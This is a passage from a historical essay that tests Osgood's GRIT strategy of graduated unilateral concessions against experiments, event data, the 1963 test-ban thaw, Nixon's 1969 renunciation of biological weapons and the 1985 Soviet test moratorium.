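The results fit Kydd's reasoning. When the first round was worth only 0.2 times the second, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves. If the three odds came up equally often, about half of all players would have been trustworthy, so this share is little better than chance. When the first round was worth twice the second, trustworthy players made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves, but far fewer players cooperated at all. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round's relative value was between these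 extremes.

Cooperation was still disappointingly low. With all levels of trust combined, two trustworthy players both cooperated in the second round just over 40% of the time at best, when the first round was worth 0.6 times the second. When each had a two-in-three chance of facing a trustworthy partner, the rate peaked at 54%. At the lowest level of trust, 60 to 80% of pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate even at moderate stakes.

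Some of this was unwarranted pessimism. When cooperating in the first round was the sensible choice for a trustworthy player, 43.4% of choices were to refuse. In one high-trust condition, cooperating first was worth 91 cents on average and refusing was worth 65. Trustworthy players who refused also learned less from what they saw, guessing the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for those who had cooperated. Experience did not help, as behaviour hardly changed over a session.

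Osgood was probably right that some people see hostility in a friendly act even when doing so costs them money. This counts somewhat against his strategy, because an initiator cannot know in advance whether such a person is in charge on the other side. However, the players could not send messages and had only two rounds, so the experiment did not test the announcements or the long series of steps that Osgood proposed.

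Students playing for cents also differ from governments because they have no generals, voters or shareholders to satisfy. The experiments don't test rivalry among several players, since no third player gains while the two hold back. Yoder and Haynes cite earlier research in which undergraduates and military officers made significantly different choices and responded differently to uncertainty. They expect the difference to matter less in an abstract game, and they trust the direction of their results more than the exact rates, which seems the right way to treat all of these experiments.

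A few researchers have made the game more like an arms race. In Pilisuk's *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (1984), players could ask to inspect each other's level of armament before they moved, and could refuse such requests. They could also launch a surprise attack that ended the game. Pilisuk was interested in how players used inspection to communicate their intentions, which is the purpose of a transparency step. The surprise attack adds a danger that most of the other games leave out, a single loss from which a player cannot recover.

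### Scoring what governments did

Political scientists have looked for the same patterns in the record of what states did to each other. They code each event in news reports by its date, the country that acted, the country it acted towards and the type of act. Each type has a weight on a scale from extreme hostility to close cooperation, so a military attack counts heavily as hostility and a grant of aid counts heavily as cooperation. Adding up the weights for a month gives one number for how the United States treated the Soviet Union and another for how the Soviet Union treated the United States.

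The fullest study of this kind for the Cold War is *Three-Way Street* (1990), by the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman. They used three separate collections of events to follow relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 into the late 1980s. This gave them six series of numbers, one for each country's conduct towards each of the others. They analysed the series with vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each series from the recent past of all of them. They count it as reciprocity if, for example, earlier Soviet conduct helps to predict American conduct after allowing for what the United States had itself been doing. If a country's own past conduct is the better predictor, they call this policy inertia, meaning that the country is acting from routine.

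Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and judged it effective in bringing about cooperation. Relations improved over the decades, "two steps forward, one step back". Their follow-up article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), corrected what they saw as errors of measurement and specification in earlier research, much of which had left China out. It described the conduct of all three powers as a fairly stable mixture of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. A change in one of the three relationships did not carry over equally to the other two.

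Routine affects how long an initiator should wait for a response. Suppose that a government's score towards its rival each month is 60% of its own score the month before plus 20% of the rival's. (The numbers are again invented.) Both begin at zero, and the rival makes one concession that scores 10. The government's score rises to 2 the next month, then falls to 1.2 and 0.7. If the rival instead makes a concession of 10 every month, the government's score rises to 2, 3.2 and 3.9, and eventually approaches 5. A rival that stopped after one month would have seen less than half of that response, and might well have taken it for no response at all. Routine alone can therefore make a government respond slowly enough to justify Osgood's rule of persistence, although in this example even a patient initiator gets back only half of what it gives.

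Later studies found reciprocity in other conflicts. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* applied the same method to 12 pairs of states, using events that software had coded from news reports. It found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict, both before and after 1990. Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997), in *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*, built weekly series for the parties to the war in Bosnia from 1992 to 1995 and found both reciprocity and what they call inverse response, or bullying. A party that responds inversely gives way under pressure and becomes more hostile when the other side is accommodating, so a friendly first step toward it makes matters worse.

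### Why the record cannot show that concessions worked

One time series can help predict another without causing it. Two governments may both soften because a crisis has passed or because each is short of money, and the one that moves a month earlier will look like the initiator. They may also have agreed on the whole exchange in private, so that the first public step did not cause the second. If a government expects a concession and responds before it comes, the response will appear in the data before its cause. Goldstein and Freeman tested this last possibility as an alternative to both routine and reciprocity.

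The news reports are also a problem because newspapers cover a tiny share of what governments do and favour the dramatic and the new. An editor who has just run a story about a concession may be more likely to print the reply, which would make governments appear somewhat more reciprocal than they were. The supplement to *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale*, a later study of many pairs of countries, includes checks on how biased news data would affect its results. Such checks help with the quality of the record, but they cannot recover private talks that no reporter knew about.

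Even a true causal estimate would be an average over thousands of ordinary events, such as visits, protests and trade deals. Few of these were announced as part of a policy of reducing tension, and many were replies to earlier events. A tendency to return like for like would fit tit-for-tat as well as GRIT, so it cannot show which policy a government should adopt. It does count against the view that pressure generally produces concessions, which implies that cooperation would tend to follow hostility.

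Goldstein and Freeman came closer to Osgood's question when they traced events after six individual initiatives. Two were by the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai, in 1955 and 1957, two by American presidents, Johnson in 1966 and Nixon in 1972, and two by the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, in 1985 and 1986. The statistics provide a baseline for such cases by indicating what each country would probably have done if it had carried on as before. But leaders choose when to make an initiative, and they are likely to do so when they think the other side is ready. A good response may therefore owe as much to the timing as to the concession, and separating the two requires knowing what each government believed and wanted when it acted.

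## The United States and the Soviet Union in 1963

Supporters of GRIT usually cite the summer of 1963 first. That June, President Kennedy made a conciliatory speech and promised to refrain from some nuclear tests. Within two months the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on an emergency communications link and signed a treaty limiting tests. The American government has since published many of the telegrams and private messages from this period, which give some idea of what each side already wanted when it acted.

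### The speech of 10 June

Kennedy spoke at American University in Washington eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In the speech, *American University Commencement* (Kennedy, 1963), he asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Soviet Union and recalled that at least 20 million people there had died in the Second World War. He described a cycle in which "suspicion on one side breeds suspicion on the other", an idea very close to Osgood's mirror image.

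Kennedy then announced that he, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the British prime minister Harold Macmillan had agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow on a treaty banning all nuclear tests. He also said the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so".

In *Arms Control without Treaties?*, Bunn and Holloway (1998) find the language of the speech similar to GRIT but class the halt itself as conditional reciprocity, in which the initiator acts only if the rival does something specified in return. Kennedy's halt fits that description only partly, because it took effect at once and the condition governed how long it would last. Read strictly, the condition covered every country, so a French test in the atmosphere would also have released the United States from the halt. The Soviet Union had cited French tests as its justification when it broke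 an earlier moratorium in 1961.

Kennedy's next sentence, "We will not be the first to resume", shows how modest the step was. Each country had ended its latest series of atmospheric tests in late 1962, so he was promising not to start another. The promise did have some military drawback, since Kennedy had said in March 1962, as The Harvard Crimson reported, that the United States needed atmospheric tests mainly to develop a defence against missiles. But the United States kept its arsenal, could still test underground, and could resume atmospheric tests as soon as anyone else did.

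### The Soviet responses in June

The quickest response was in broadcasting. According to Matthew Bunn's *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023), the Soviet government switched off its radio jammers to let its citizens hear the speech on Voice of America, and printed the full text in the newspapers Pravda and Izvestia, including a remark that Americans had no need to jam foreign broadcasts. These steps gave up a little of the government's control over how its citizens saw the United States. The United States could not reciprocate in kind because it was not jamming any broadcasts.

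The Soviet Union also refrained from testing, which matched Kennedy's step, but Bunn notes that it made no formal announcement. It had not been testing in the atmosphere that spring either, so an outside observer could not tell whether Kennedy had influenced it.

Five days after the speech, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. This was a different kind of concession from Kennedy's and nominally a larger one. How much the Soviet Union actually gave up is uncertain, because both countries were by then relying increasingly on missiles.

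The two governments agreed on the hotline, a direct link between Moscow and Washington for use in a crisis, within ten days of the speech. Kennedy had already referred to a "proposed arrangement" for such a line in the speech, though accounts of the thaw often list the hotline among the speech's results. It cost almost nothing, and neither side could have it without the other, so it was a small negotiated agreement rather than a reply to a concession.

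The speech did not take Khrushchev entirely by surprise, although Osgood's rules would have required it to. Kennedy's team had consulted Soviet officials informally beforehand. American University's *Norman Cousins* describes how Cousins, an American magazine editor, acted as a go-between for the two leaders. Bunn and Holloway found that in most of the Cold War cases where a unilateral step led to cooperation, the two sides had talked before either acted.

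### The treaty of 5 August

Khrushchev received the American and British negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, on 15 July. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks quotes Harriman's report that Khrushchev refused any inspection and withdrew his earlier offer of two or three. His refusal ended the dispute over inspection that had blocked a test ban for years, although not in the way Kennedy had hoped. Harriman and Hailsham answered that their governments still preferred a complete ban, but would accept one without inspection that covered tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

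The negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, and the three governments signed it in Moscow on 5 August. The US Senate approved it on 24 September, and it came into force on 10 October. An official arms control history from the LBJ Library (2025) places the withdrawal of the inspection offer after the signing, but Harriman's telegram of 15 July, which is better evidence, places it earlier.

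The treaty banned the tests that other countries could detect from a distance. An explosion in the air releases radioactive debris that drifts across borders, and distant instruments can also detect explosions in space or under water. An underground explosion mainly produces seismic waves, which can look like those of a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union maintained that each country's own seismic instruments were enough. The two governments could not agree, so the treaty allowed underground tests, provided that no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders.

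The treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, whose fallout had contaminated even mothers' milk. But it did little to stop the United States or the Soviet Union from developing new weapons. Over the following decades, both countries conducted more tests underground than they had above ground before the treaty. Clinton St. Quarterly printed the complaint that the treaty's ultimate effect was "the legitimization of the testing", which is too harsh given the end of those atmospheric tests.

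Exempting underground tests was nevertheless a Soviet concession. Moscow had resisted the idea partly because it thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in underground testing, according to a Hoover Institution history of American arms control. Five weeks after Kennedy promised not to resume one kind of test, Khrushchev gave up a long-held position. In the same meeting, however, he withdrew his offer of inspections.

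Khrushchev also agreed on 15 July that France need not be an original signatory, after Harriman accepted that it was important for France to join later. France and China never signed, and both went on to test in the atmosphere, so a treaty that required every nuclear power to take part would have failed. The three signatories could proceed without the others because the American and Soviet arsenals were so large that no newcomer could overtake them by testing for a few more years.

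### Wheat, orbit, plutonium and troops

In October 1963 Kennedy approved sales of surplus American wheat to the Soviet Union, which had suffered a poor harvest. The Soviet Union paid for the grain, so this was trade and needed no matching concession. The main drawback for Kennedy was criticism at home. In the same month both governments supported a United Nations resolution against placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit. They made separate but identical declarations, each giving up a weapon that neither had deployed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the commitment binding.

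Lyndon Johnson became president after Kennedy's assassination on 22 November. The next American step came in January 1964, when he ordered a 25% cut in the production of enriched uranium and the closure of four plutonium reactors. Enriched uranium and plutonium are the fissile materials that make nuclear weapons explode. Johnson expected the cuts to challenge other countries to do the same, according to a history of the American atomic programme hosted by ICAAD. He added a transparency step to this restraint by offering inspection of one of the reactors, as an editors' note in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* collection mentions.

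In a message on 9 March, Johnson proposed that the two countries announce further cuts together. Khrushchev was slow to reply, which worried American officials. On 17 April Johnson told Khrushchev he would announce another American cut on 20 April, and asked whether he could mention parallel Soviet action. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev agreed to make a statement the same day.

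Johnson announced a new cut that, together with the earlier reductions, would lower American production of plutonium by 20% and of enriched uranium by 40%. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the announcement shows that Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, had recommended the new cut on 13 February. The United States therefore seems to have had its own reasons for making it, whatever the Soviet Union did.

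Khrushchev promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors and to make some reduction in uranium-235, the form of uranium used in weapons. He gave Johnson no figure for the uranium because he intended to take account of production by all the NATO countries and knew nothing of France's plans. The two sides therefore took similar kinds of steps, but not of equal size. The United States reduced existing output, while the Soviet Union gave up future growth in plutonium production. Neither side could verify what the other had done. Khrushchev wrote that this was "not a disarmament measure", but he thought the method of "mutual example" could work elsewhere.

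The method also extended to military budgets and troops in Germany, and Khrushchev made the first proposals on both. On 15 July 1963, ten days before the negotiators initialled the test ban, he suggested to Harriman that both sides freeze their military budgets and agree on the number of forces in East and West Germany. By April 1964 he was writing of a "mutual reduction of military budgets" as already under way. He also pledged to reduce Soviet forces in East Germany if the United States withdrew more than the 7,500 men it already planned to bring home and West Germany did not enlarge its army to compensate.

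Bunn and Holloway put the eventual withdrawals at about 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops. These withdrawals were modest and easy to reverse. The exchange ended when the Soviet leadership removed Khrushchev in October 1964 and the United States expanded the war in Vietnam from 1965.

### Etzioni's "The Kennedy Experiment"

In his 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment", Etzioni treated these events as a test of gradualism, his own version of the strategy. He concluded that the steps had eased tension but had stalled by the autumn of 1963. Clinton St. Quarterly quotes his reasons for the stall. The administration thought Western hopes for further agreements were too high. Allies, above all West Germany, objected more and more bitterly. With an election year approaching, the administration also did not seem to want more accommodation with Moscow before the vote.

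Etzioni also noticed a danger that American officials had apparently not foreseen. The Soviet Union began to offer initiatives of its own, rather than exploit American restraint as critics had warned, and Washington had to reciprocate or spoil the new mood. Either way, it "could lose control of the experiment". Khrushchev's proposals of 15 July on budgets and troops support his point. An initiator that invites a response in some form may get one it does not want to answer.

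Matthew Bunn argues in *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013) that Etzioni missed the steps that continued under Johnson. Bunn's father, George, had described some of them in a law review article. Johnson saw these steps as part of the same sequence. His *Statement by the President on the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (1964) lists the test ban, the hotline, the resolution on space and the fissile-material cuts together as "the first steps down the pathway to disarmament".

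Bunn's correction weakens one of Etzioni's explanations in particular. Johnson announced both of his fissile-material cuts in 1964, an election year, and his advisers reported that Congress had generally received the second one well. Allies' objections mattered more, since France found that cut unsatisfactory and Khrushchev used uncertainty about France to avoid giving a figure. Kennedy had begun the exchange with a public speech that raised hopes around the world. By April 1964, Johnson and Khrushchev were using private messages to agree on what each would announce and when. This kept public expectations under control, but it was closer to informal bargaining than to Osgood's method.

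### What else could explain the thaw

Many writers give most of the credit to the Cuban missile crisis. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the leaders probably would not have signed the treaty without the shock of coming so close to nuclear war. It adds that Khrushchev badly needed relief from the cost of the arms race. The two leaders had also traded restraint once before Kennedy spoke. To end the crisis, the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. But fear of war alone did not produce a test ban, and negotiations after the crisis got stuck on inspections again.

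Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, see longer-term causes. As each superpower became able to destroy the other, both became more willing to accept the existing division of power. Both also faced restless allies and pressure for change at home. Wenger and Suri warn against treating the nuclear stalemate as the whole explanation, since the arms race continued despite it. They see Kennedy's speech as one expression of a wider movement towards compromise.

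The test-ban talks were also well under way. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes negotiations in Geneva that had begun during a joint moratorium in 1958. Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow meeting before the speech, so the speech cannot have caused the meeting. Some of the later steps were already under discussion too. According to a note in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, American and British officials were considering on 12 July whether to raise an end to fissile-material production and a ban on bombs in orbit in Moscow.

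The 1958 moratorium is a useful comparison because it involved much the same concession. The Soviet Union stopped testing in March of that year, and the United States followed in November. Both said they wanted to help the negotiations, but the talks failed amid mutual suspicion and disputes over inspection, and both countries resumed testing in 1961. Halting tests was therefore not enough to produce a treaty. The difference in July 1963 was that both countries were willing to leave underground tests out of the treaty.

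The Soviet dispute with China may explain part of that willingness. On 18 July Harriman reported a theory that Khrushchev's main concern was his struggle with the Chinese communists. According to this theory, Khrushchev could not persuade China to accept a test ban, so he would try to bring in as many other countries as possible and leave China isolated. The American government had its own reason to want this result, since Kennedy had said in June that a treaty would help check the further spread of nuclear arms. Harriman was guessing at Khrushchev's motives, but the Chinese government seems to have read the situation similarly. After the cuts of April 1964, it accused the United States of siding with Khrushchev in the dispute.

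The best evidence that the speech had an effect comes from Khrushchev. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on it records that he told Harriman on 26 July that it was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt", and that he hoped Kennedy would go further. But he said this the day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, when praise came easily, and he had an interest in encouraging more of the same. The Soviet decision in June to stop jamming the American broadcast of the speech and to print the full text is harder to discount, because there was no treaty to celebrate yet.

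Khrushchev had tried something similar. Between 1953 and 1961 he cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men, a far larger concession than Kennedy offered in 1963. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda that economic conditions had forced on him, and made no cooperative response. His boasts about Soviet missiles made one less likely. When Kennedy sought more money for missiles and called up reserves during the Berlin crisis of 1961, Khrushchev publicly abandoned the latest round of cuts. His larger concession achieved less than Kennedy's, so each government's response seems to have depended more on what it was ready to believe and what it wanted than on the size of the step.

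On this evidence, the speech probably made the treaty easier, and perhaps quicker, to reach by persuading Khrushchev that Kennedy was serious and by preparing Americans to accept an agreement. It did not create the interests that the treaty served. On atmospheric tests, the two governments were already close to the assurance game described earlier, in which a first step has the best chance of working. The speech changed nothing on underground tests, where they were much further from such a game.

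### Whether Kennedy knew of GRIT

Matthew Bunn writes in his Belfer Center article that Kennedy was familiar with *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, and Bunn later described the initiative as drawing on Osgood's ideas. The documents support less than that. Bidgood found the book listed twice in a guide to Kennedy's papers, once as a copy that a man named Harvey Sanford had sent from Ann Arbor, Michigan. The listings show that the book reached the White House, but not that Kennedy read it. Osgood did not join an advisory board of the government's arms control agency until 1964.

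Kennedy could have met the idea elsewhere. Osgood had published an essay on it in *The Liberal Papers*, a 1962 collection edited by the Democratic congressman James Roosevelt, and had spoken about it publicly since at least 1961. The most important witness against a direct influence is McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Bundy said in the 1980s that he had not heard of GRIT until quite recently, and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Bundy may have forgotten, or Kennedy may have read something he never discussed with him. But if Bundy was right, Kennedy had not planned the graduated series that Osgood thought essential, and the later steps came about one at a time, several of them at Khrushchev's suggestion.

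## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

In 1963 Kennedy promised only that the United States would not be the first to resume one kind of nuclear test. President Richard Nixon went further on 25 November 1969, when he renounced all biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating, and demanded nothing in return. He told the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a UNIDIR study (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), found no sign that Washington had sounded out Moscow beforehand.

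Nixon continued research on defence against biological weapons, including immunisation and ways of controlling the spread of disease. Outsiders find this exception hard to police, because a laboratory that develops a vaccine may handle the same microbes as one that develops a weapon. He also kept the American stockpile of chemical weapons, but renounced their first use. He promised to seek the Senate's approval for the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

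The announcement did not settle whether toxins were covered. Toxins are poisons produced by living things, such as botulinum toxin, which comes from a bacterium. They do not multiply or spread from person to person, so the army could argue that they were chemical weapons. But producing them meant growing bacteria in bulk, in the kind of plant Nixon had just promised to give up. If the United States had continued, it would have had trouble convincing anyone that it had stopped making biological weapons. In February 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, however they were made.

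### Why the step looked cheap

Nixon's scientific advisers had told him that biological weapons acted slowly, stored poorly and had unpredictable effects. A week before the announcement, the National Security Council judged their "military retaliatory value" to be "not great". The United States had only a limited stock of biological weapons and a very large nuclear arsenal, which was a more reliable way to deter or answer an attack. It could therefore easily meet Osgood's condition that the initiator keep its ability to retaliate.

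Nixon was also under pressure at home. Five thousand scientists had petitioned for a review of American policy, and open-air tests of the nerve agent VX and the dumping of chemical weapons at sea had caused public rows. Abroad, the Soviet Union called the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam "a crime against humanity". Nearly all of these complaints were about chemicals. By giving up biological weapons, Nixon could make a substantial concession to his critics and still keep the chemical arsenal, which his advisers valued more.

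He had a further reason to want other countries to follow. The Central Intelligence Agency had reported in 1964 that many less developed countries would face few obstacles to acquiring some biological or chemical capability. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would help such countries far more than it would help a nuclear superpower. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, therefore treats the renunciation as partly an attempt to mislead other countries into thinking that these weapons had little military use, when secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. If so, the United States gave up a more effective weapon than it admitted, though it still had little reason to use it.

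Giving up a weapon of doubtful value makes sense for the initiator, but it is weak evidence of goodwill. A Soviet general could have believed Nixon's announcement and concluded only that the Americans had better weapons, and he would have been largely right. Nixon had little interest in the subject. He left the renunciation out of his memoirs and spoke dismissively in private of the treaty that followed.

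### The convention of 1972

Britain had suggested in 1968 that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and it presented a draft treaty in August 1969. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty for both. Nixon endorsed the principles of the British draft in his November announcement and said he hoped other nations would "follow suit".

Nine months later, American diplomats reported signs that the Soviet position was changing. By the end of March 1971 the Soviet Union had submitted its own draft, limited to biological weapons and toxins. The two superpowers then did most of the negotiating between themselves and released identical texts on 5 August 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975.

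It is hard to say how much of this was due to Nixon. Bidgood and Revill credit the renunciation with building momentum, but they also point to worsening relations between Moscow and Beijing and the strain of the arms race on both superpowers' economies. Both governments cared more about the nuclear talks and seem to have used this treaty as a way into them. But the renunciation left the United States with no programme to protect, so it could support a ban that required nothing more of it. The Soviet Union could also no longer defend its position by pointing to the American one.

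The convention bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins except for peaceful or protective purposes, and requires them to destroy any weapons they have. It did not create a body to carry out inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The historian Nicholas Sims, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, thinks the superpowers "gutted" the British draft.

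The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so a country that intended to cheat gave up almost nothing by signing it. Trustworthy rivals and exploiters both had good reason to sign, so the Soviet signature was almost no evidence of what the Soviet Union would do.

### The programme behind the signature

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since about 1928 and had weaponised several diseases, including smallpox, plague and anthrax. By the late 1960s the programme had stagnated, and one of its scientists later said that the military command had considered closing it. At some point between 1969 and 1971, the government decided to rebuild it on a much larger scale. Zilinskas (2016) gives these dates in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, which draws largely on interviews with the programme's scientists. Soviet diplomats were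 thus moving towards a ban at about the time their government was preparing to break it.

A secret Soviet edict of 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that reported to a directorate of the Ministry of Defence. The programme began in about 1972, the year of the Biological Weapons Convention. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make microbes deadlier, hardier or more resistant to treatment. In one project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they tried to combine a bacterium with a virus so that the antibiotic that killed the bacterium would release the virus.

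In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, counts more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan for research, testing and manufacture. A press article, *Planning a Plague*, puts the staff at 25,000, but the archives that could confirm the figure are closed.

The first serious public clue came in 1979, when an anthrax outbreak at a weapons facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. According to the National Security Archive, an American research institute that publishes declassified documents, the American and Soviet governments argued about the outbreak throughout the 1980s. They could not settle the dispute because the United States had no right to inspect the site.

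In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and began to describe the programme. Internal Soviet papers published by the National Security Archive show that officials in Moscow chose to keep concealing it even after he defected. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop. His government promised Britain and the United States access to the military's biological institutes, but they never got it. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has maintained that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

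For 17 years after the convention opened for signature, the United States had no well-placed witness to what the Soviet Union was doing. A secret violation is harder for GRIT to handle than an open refusal. An initiator cannot apply Osgood's rules for silence or exploitation if it does not know what has happened, and a false response tempts it to take a bolder step next. The United States went on to reach larger agreements with Moscow in May 1972, on long-range nuclear missiles and on defences against them. But those agreements did not rest on the trust that the biological convention had seemed to justify, because satellites could count missile silos.

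### Whether the renunciation encouraged the programme

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) describes how they used a double agent to confuse the Soviets about a test near Johnston Island in the Pacific. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a statement to Congress by the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg, messages sent through a double agent after the renunciation in November 1969 claimed that the United States was continuing a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year.

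Those months fall almost exactly within the period when the Soviet government decided to expand its biological weapons programme. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the programme, called the deception "a horrendous mistake", but the Federation of American Scientists summarises them as concluding that it may have reinforced something the Soviets already believed.

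They probably believed it already. Garthoff found a reference in a Soviet archive index to a decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match an extensive American programme, which did exist at the time. The KGB, the Soviet security service, later told scientists in the secret laboratories that the American programme was continuing. A 1970 article in an American army journal may also have fed the suspicion. It discussed "ethnic weapons", which would exploit inherited differences between populations. Zilinskas points out that a similar article in a Soviet military journal would almost always have had official approval, and Soviet officers probably assumed the same of the American one.

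The United States eventually provided good evidence that it had disarmed. It let American and foreign journalists watch the disposal of its stocks, and in August 1972 it showed the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, former weapons buildings that it was turning into cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial. But according to Bidgood and Revill, the destruction and conversion began only in July 1971, more than a year and a half after the announcement. Until then, Moscow had Nixon's word and a series of secret messages contradicting it. Moscow may well have made its decision before there was anything to see. Earlier evidence might not have helped, since Sergei Rogov, a senior Russian academic, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did.

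Others in Moscow may not have been deceived. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had closed, although he infers this from their access to raw reports and has no document that proves it. He gives most of the responsibility to two men who could both benefit from a story about American cheating, whether or not it was true. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern genetics, which the Soviet state had suppressed for decades under the influence of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Ovchinnikov supposedly remarked that the Party would never pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme, had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

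Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's announcement could have strengthened the case of Smirnov's opponents, who were already saying that biological weapons had no military use. If he is right, the announcement worked against the Soviet programme, and the renunciation alone is unlikely to have caused the programme's expansion. The American deception probably made the expansion easier to justify, but the ambitions of Ovchinnikov and Smirnov might have been enough without it. Many former Soviet weapons scientists also told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they thought China was the intended target. The Soviet Union and China had fought on their border in 1969, and no American concession could have removed that motive.

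What the United States should have done differently depends on which account is right. If the Soviet leaders sincerely feared a secret American programme, the two sides were in something like the assurance game, and quicker, more thorough proof of American disarmament might have changed the Soviet decision. If the leaders knew there was no such programme and saw a chance to gain an undetectable advantage, further American openness would have achieved nothing. Inspections on Soviet territory might have exposed them, but the convention did not provide for any.

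### What going first cost the United States

Keeping an American arsenal would have done little to reduce the danger from the Soviet programme. Soviet planners seem to have considered using smallpox or plague against people who had survived a nuclear war. The United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation, and biological weapons of its own would not have protected those survivors. Vaccines and treatments might have, and Nixon had kept the research that produces them. The Soviet programme also developed diseases of livestock and crops as weapons. Zilinskas judges that the NATO countries were badly prepared for these, but that was a failure of defence that destroying the American stockpile did not cause.

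Openness also created a more direct problem, because disclosures that prove a weapon is gone can teach others how to build it. In the 1970s the United States declassified many documents from its old programme, and Soviet engineers apparently read them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that one Soviet bomblet for spreading disease closely resembled an American design described in those papers. The government moved to reclassify much of the material in 2001, but by then it had long been too late to recall the copies.

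Still, the United States obtained a ban that most states have since joined, and it somewhat constrained even the Soviet Union, which broke it. Moscow had to keep its biological weapons programme more secret than its nuclear one. It could not use the weapons to deter anyone because it could not admit to having them. Russia still denies the programme rather than defending it.

The United States could tolerate a false response because it was better off without biological weapons even if nobody else gave them up, and its nuclear arsenal protected it against cheating. A party that gives up something it would need if its rival cheated has no such protection, and 17 years of undetected violation could ruin it.

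## Test moratoria that rivals did not match, 1985 and 2022

In 1985 the Soviet Union began a moratorium on nuclear tests, and the United States openly refused to match it. Mikhail Gorbachev had become Soviet leader in March, as relations were slowly recovering from the crisis of 1983. On 10 June he wrote to President Ronald Reagan, proposing among much else that the nuclear powers stop all test explosions "as soon as possible". He wrote far more about American plans for missile defences in space. Secretary of State George Shultz remarked in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* that at first glance the letter did not contain anything particularly new.

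Gorbachev wrote again on 28 July, this time to announce that the Soviet Union would stop testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, whatever the United States did. He made the decision public the next day in a statement that the Soviet diplomat Safronchuk (1985) passed to the United Nations in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. The halt would run until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States also refrained from testing. It applied to underground tests, the only kind the 1963 treaty still allowed.

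American officials had some warning of the test halt. In April, replying to a private American group, Soviet officials had suggested a halt starting on 6 August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. Earlier that month, Gorbachev had stopped deploying SS-20 missiles, which could reach Western Europe, and asked the United States to stop deploying its own missiles there. Reagan refused because he thought this would lock in a large Soviet lead. The test halt was therefore the second Soviet moratorium in four months that seemed to suit Moscow's position.

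### Nineteen months of waiting

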